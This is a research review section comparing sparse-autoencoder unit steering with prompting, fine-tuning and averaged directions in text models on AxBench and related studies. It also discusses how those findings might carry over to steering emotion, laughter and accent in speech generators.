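### Units against simple baselines on AxBench

In January 2025, a benchmark called AxBench made the case for SAE steering look much weaker. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, took concepts from existing labels of SAE units for Gemma 2, a family of open text models from Google. Each method had to work a concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model then rated every answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

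score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. *Steering LLMs?*, a reply from May 2026 by Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen, gives examples. When steered towards alcohol, a model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. This response scored 1.5. When steered towards China, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and the response scored 0.

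Across two sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers in each, prompting scored 0.894 on average, steering with an averaged direction scored 0.239, and steering with a single SAE unit scored 0.165. Prompting had two advantages, because another language model wrote the prompts and Gemma's developers had trained it to follow instructions. The averaged direction had neither advantage and still scored higher than the single units.

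### Choosing units by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench tested many of the wrong units. They distinguish input units, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output units, which make particular words more likely. Strongly turning up an input unit that responds to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Turning up an output unit for "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

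To find output units, they compare a unit's direction with the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then turn the unit up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

P = (1 − r / V) × p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. In a sample from every layer of the two Gemma models, high output scores were concentrated in the last third, and few units scored highly as both input and output units.

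The table shows AxBench scores for the larger Gemma 2 model. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Averaged direction | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE unit, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE unit, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE unit with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

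Arad and colleagues improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 by selecting units, compared with their own rerun of AxBench before they removed any. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is true only against the original AxBench result. Their rerun scored higher than the original, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judging model is inconsistent.

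The filtered averages also appear to cover only the concepts whose units passed, while the other methods were tested on every concept. The comparison is fair as evidence that the output score identifies good units, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to steer toward a concept whose unit failed.

The selection method would need some changes for speech. A speech generator's backbone also has a vocabulary, but its entries are codes for short stretches of sound, so a reader couldn't interpret a list of 20 codes. Researchers could instead collect the codes that are unusually common in laughter, then check which units make them more likely. This would take much less computation than generating and scoring audio for every unit, but it would miss laughter that depends on the order of the codes.

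Another selection score doesn't need readable tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, turn up each unit and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes, in either direction. Selecting units by this score raised average steering scores on three text models from 0.133–0.171 to 0.289–0.399. They report an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but the mean scores they give for the three models imply about 30%. The same calculation would work on speech tokens, but a unit that makes a speech generator stutter could also score highly, so researchers would still have to listen to the result.

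### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the method for naming units. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each unit, they measured how often it was active in a post and tested whether that frequency predicted a tag. They removed rare tags and units with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each unit.

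On several forums, single units scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench and far better than the original SAE result. Prompting still scored higher, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" does not extend to prompting, the simplest baseline.

The comparison with LoRA is also indirect. Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on their own topics. Their topics may have been easier. Prompting improved on them too, which they suggest is because the model understood the simpler labels better. Keeping the best matches also favours topics for which the SAE has a good unit. They also tried a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, but could not steer it well.

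These results still weaken the original conclusion that SAE units steer badly. Poor labels and poor selection explain much of the AxBench result, and both problems are probably worse in speech. Speech researchers can use the same matching procedure to address them, because it needs only labeled recordings. Aparin and colleagues already named units for laughter and other sounds in a similar way, but did not test editing them.

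### Whether readable units steer better

Wang and colleagues compared interpretability scores with AxBench steering scores for 90 SAEs for three text models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. To get the interpretability scores, the researchers had a language model describe units in each SAE and predict which new texts would activate them.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between how interpretable the SAEs were and how well they steered was 0.298, which means that in a randomly chosen pair, the more interpretable SAE would steer better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active units per token, and there was no clear relationship in those with 320 or more.

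They also report that the relationship disappears once researchers select units by their effect on the output, with a correlation of −0.069. The correlation is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result does not show that interpretability stops mattering.

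The findings from speech generators are similar, in that the properties that units predicted best were often not the ones they changed most. But Wang and colleagues calculated their correlation across whole dictionaries, while the speech study calculated its correlation across properties within one dictionary, so comparing the two values cannot show whether the relationship is weaker in speech or text. The CosyVoice 3 dictionaries would be good candidates for repeating Wang and colleagues' test, because they have about the same size and sparsity as the text SAEs with the strongest relationship.

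A unit can also influence the output without pushing it in a consistent direction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual units from a text model, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in next-token predictions. Few units had the same kind of effect each time. The effects varied especially for units involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, as one would expect, since the word to be copied changes. Something similar could happen in speech if, for example, a unit marks emphasis and the model expresses it through pitch in one sentence and duration in another.

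### Units and averaged directions

Both fields have compared units with averaged directions in the same model, and the results differ within each field. A single unit did worse than an averaged direction on AxBench. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, edited many units together and usually did better. The table shows the percentage of successful outputs when they chose units by the difference in average strength:

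| Model and edit | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, averaged direction | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE units | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, none | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, averaged direction | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAE units | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 |

Steering with the units worked better than steering with the averaged direction in five of the six comparisons. The largest gain, for sentiment in Llama 2, came with less fluent text (3.98 against 4.37 on an automatic measure), so part of the gain may come from a stronger edit. On knowledge conflicts in Gemma 2, the averaged direction worked better than all four unit-selection methods that Liu and colleagues tried.

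In speech models, editing units clearly beat steering with an averaged direction only in Whisper, where researchers edited 10 to 25 units, compared with six in IndexTTS2 and two in Qwen3-TTS. The larger number of units may not explain this result, because the tasks and models also differed. In an undated experiment with a Llama language model, dlouapre found that steering with several units for the Eiffel Tower worked only slightly better than steering with one well-chosen unit.

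Liu and colleagues varied the number of units from 100 to 1,500. Success rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. Replacing half of the top 100 units with lower-ranked ones sometimes improved the result, which suggests the ranking had missed useful units. One reason is that an SAE may split a concept across several similar units, as happened with the Spanish unit in speaker embeddings. Adding units with directions similar to the top-ranked ones improved success in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, although many of the gains were small.

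### How many units carry a concept

Aparin and colleagues contrast their high counts for HuBERT with text studies in which tens of units were enough to remove a concept. Counts from other text studies make the contrast much less clear:

| What the units were for | Text models | Speech models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one topic or property | 1 for the Golden Gate Bridge | 1 for laughter, 6 for an emotion |
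| Changing a broader behaviour | 100 to 1,500 for sentiment or toxicity | 10 to 100 for invented transcripts |
| Covering most units linked to a property | 2,828 to 12,900 for a city's country | 1,152 for a vowel, about 2,000 for accent |

Hoang and colleagues got the figures for a city's country by looking for the units needed to change which country a text model associates with a city. Using a different selection method, they identified only 4 to 78 units for copying words, following rules and translating. The count therefore varies greatly within a single text model.

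The number of units selected also depends on the type of SAE. At the same layer and with the same dictionary size, the search selected 12,900 units from a ReLU dictionary and 2,828 from a TopK dictionary. These are about 20% and 4% of the units, compared with 19% for the vowel in HuBERT. This more than fourfold difference is too large to ignore when comparing totals across fields.

Speech may still spread some properties more widely than text does, but testing this would require the same kind of SAE, removal procedure and classifier for both. A model that produces both text and speech, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, would suit this test.

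### What an edit should preserve

Steering a text model towards a topic is supposed to change its words. There is usually no single correct answer, so researchers check whether the text is fluent, follows the instruction and is factually accurate. An emotion edit in a speech generator should leave every word unchanged. This makes word error rate (WER) a stricter test than an instruction-following score, because one missing "not" counts as an error even if the sentence is still fluent.

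Speech edits also have to preserve the speaker's voice, a requirement with no close equivalent in text steering. A general-knowledge test, like the one in Anthropic's bias study, would be of little use for checking edits to a speech generator that reads a fixed script, but it would make sense for a speech model that answers questions, since an edit that changes the model's tone could also make its answers worse.

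Steering too strongly damages the output of both kinds of model, but the damage can be harder to notice in speech. Strengthening the "hair" unit eventually made Gemma write the same word over and over, which any reader would notice. The strongest emotion edit to Qwen2.5-Omni made the words very inaccurate but barely lowered predicted naturalness, so a listener without the script might not notice anything wrong.

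It is unclear whether speech models tolerate less steering than text models do, because the range of −5 to 5 reported by Anthropic uses Anthropic's own scale and covers only 29 units in one model.

### What can be measured directly

Speech researchers can measure pitch in hertz and tempo in words per second, but there is no similar unit for how much a paragraph is about the Golden Gate Bridge, so AxBench uses a language model to judge that.

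That judgement can be unreliable. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards Spain and asked it for an example of a code block, it responded with Spanish comments, which the judge rated 0 for the concept. In another case, steering with a unit for "training" filled a drawing with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge again gave 0. The difference between the original AxBench result at layer 31 (0.140) and the rerun by Arad and colleagues (0.387) is larger than many differences between methods.

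Emotion and accent in speech are also hard to measure reliably, because researchers score them with classifiers that often disagree with listeners. Reliability therefore depends more on the type of property being measured than on whether the model produces speech or text. Text studies can also count some outcomes exactly, such as how often a model chooses an anti-immigration answer.

### How often each edit repeats

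The effects of repeated edits can build up over a long conversation in text and within a single sentence in speech, where clamping can limit them. The buildup is faster in speech partly because each word takes more tokens. Steering tests based on AxBench often stop at 128 tokens, which is roughly 100 English words. In CosyVoice 3, 128 tokens cover about five seconds of speech, or fewer than 20 words. An edit applied at every token therefore acts several times as often per word in speech, so the output has more chances to drift before the sentence ends.

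Speech models may not be more sensitive than language models to repeated edits. A speech token carries less information than a text token, and a small change to a speech token may be inaudible. No one seems to have applied edits of equal relative size to both kinds of model and tracked the effect token by token.

### Whether a prompt could do the same job

Prompting is the most important comparison for anyone who wants to use steering, because it requires no access to the model's activations. Prompting clearly outperforms steering on AxBench. dlouapre also found that a simple instruction in the system prompt worked better than improved SAE steering.

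Other tests are more favourable to steering. In Anthropic's preliminary experiments on political questions, steering units was about as effective as prompting and had similar side effects. In Siddique, Khalid and colleagues' *Shifting Perspectives*, steering vectors reduced social bias more than prompting did in every test. Steering may help more with bias because it is easy to prompt a model to mention a topic, but an instruction to be less biased is less specific.

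Many speech models, including HuBERT and EnCodec, do not accept instructions, so prompting is an alternative to steering mainly in newer speech generators and in language models that accept audio.

The direct comparisons of steering and instructions in speech models all used averaged directions, and their results are mixed. For emotion in CosyVoice 2, neither method was consistently better, though steering did better when the emotion contradicted the words. For transcription in Qwen2-Audio, an instruction worked better than steering alone.

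Prompting seems to have a smaller advantage over steering in these speech tests than on AxBench, but the experiments are very different. A third of AxBench's ratings are for instruction-following, which favors prompting, and speech generators may have had much less training in following instructions than text models. Steering's advantage could shrink as speech generators get better at following instructions.

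Steering may keep an advantage over instructions where words are imprecise. "Speak a little more slowly" does not specify a speed, while a user can adjust the steering strength gradually towards a target. But ordinary audio software can also easily change the tempo of generated speech, so the strongest case for steering would be a property that neither an instruction nor an audio tool can control well.

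The SAE studies of speech generators have not compared editing a unit with requesting the same change in the model's input. CosyVoice 3 would allow a simple comparison because it accepts a "[laughter]" tag and has a unit that produces laughter. Researchers could generate the same sentences with each method, adjust the unit until listeners heard about as much laughter as with the tag, and then compare the missing words, the speaker's voice and the timing of the laugh.
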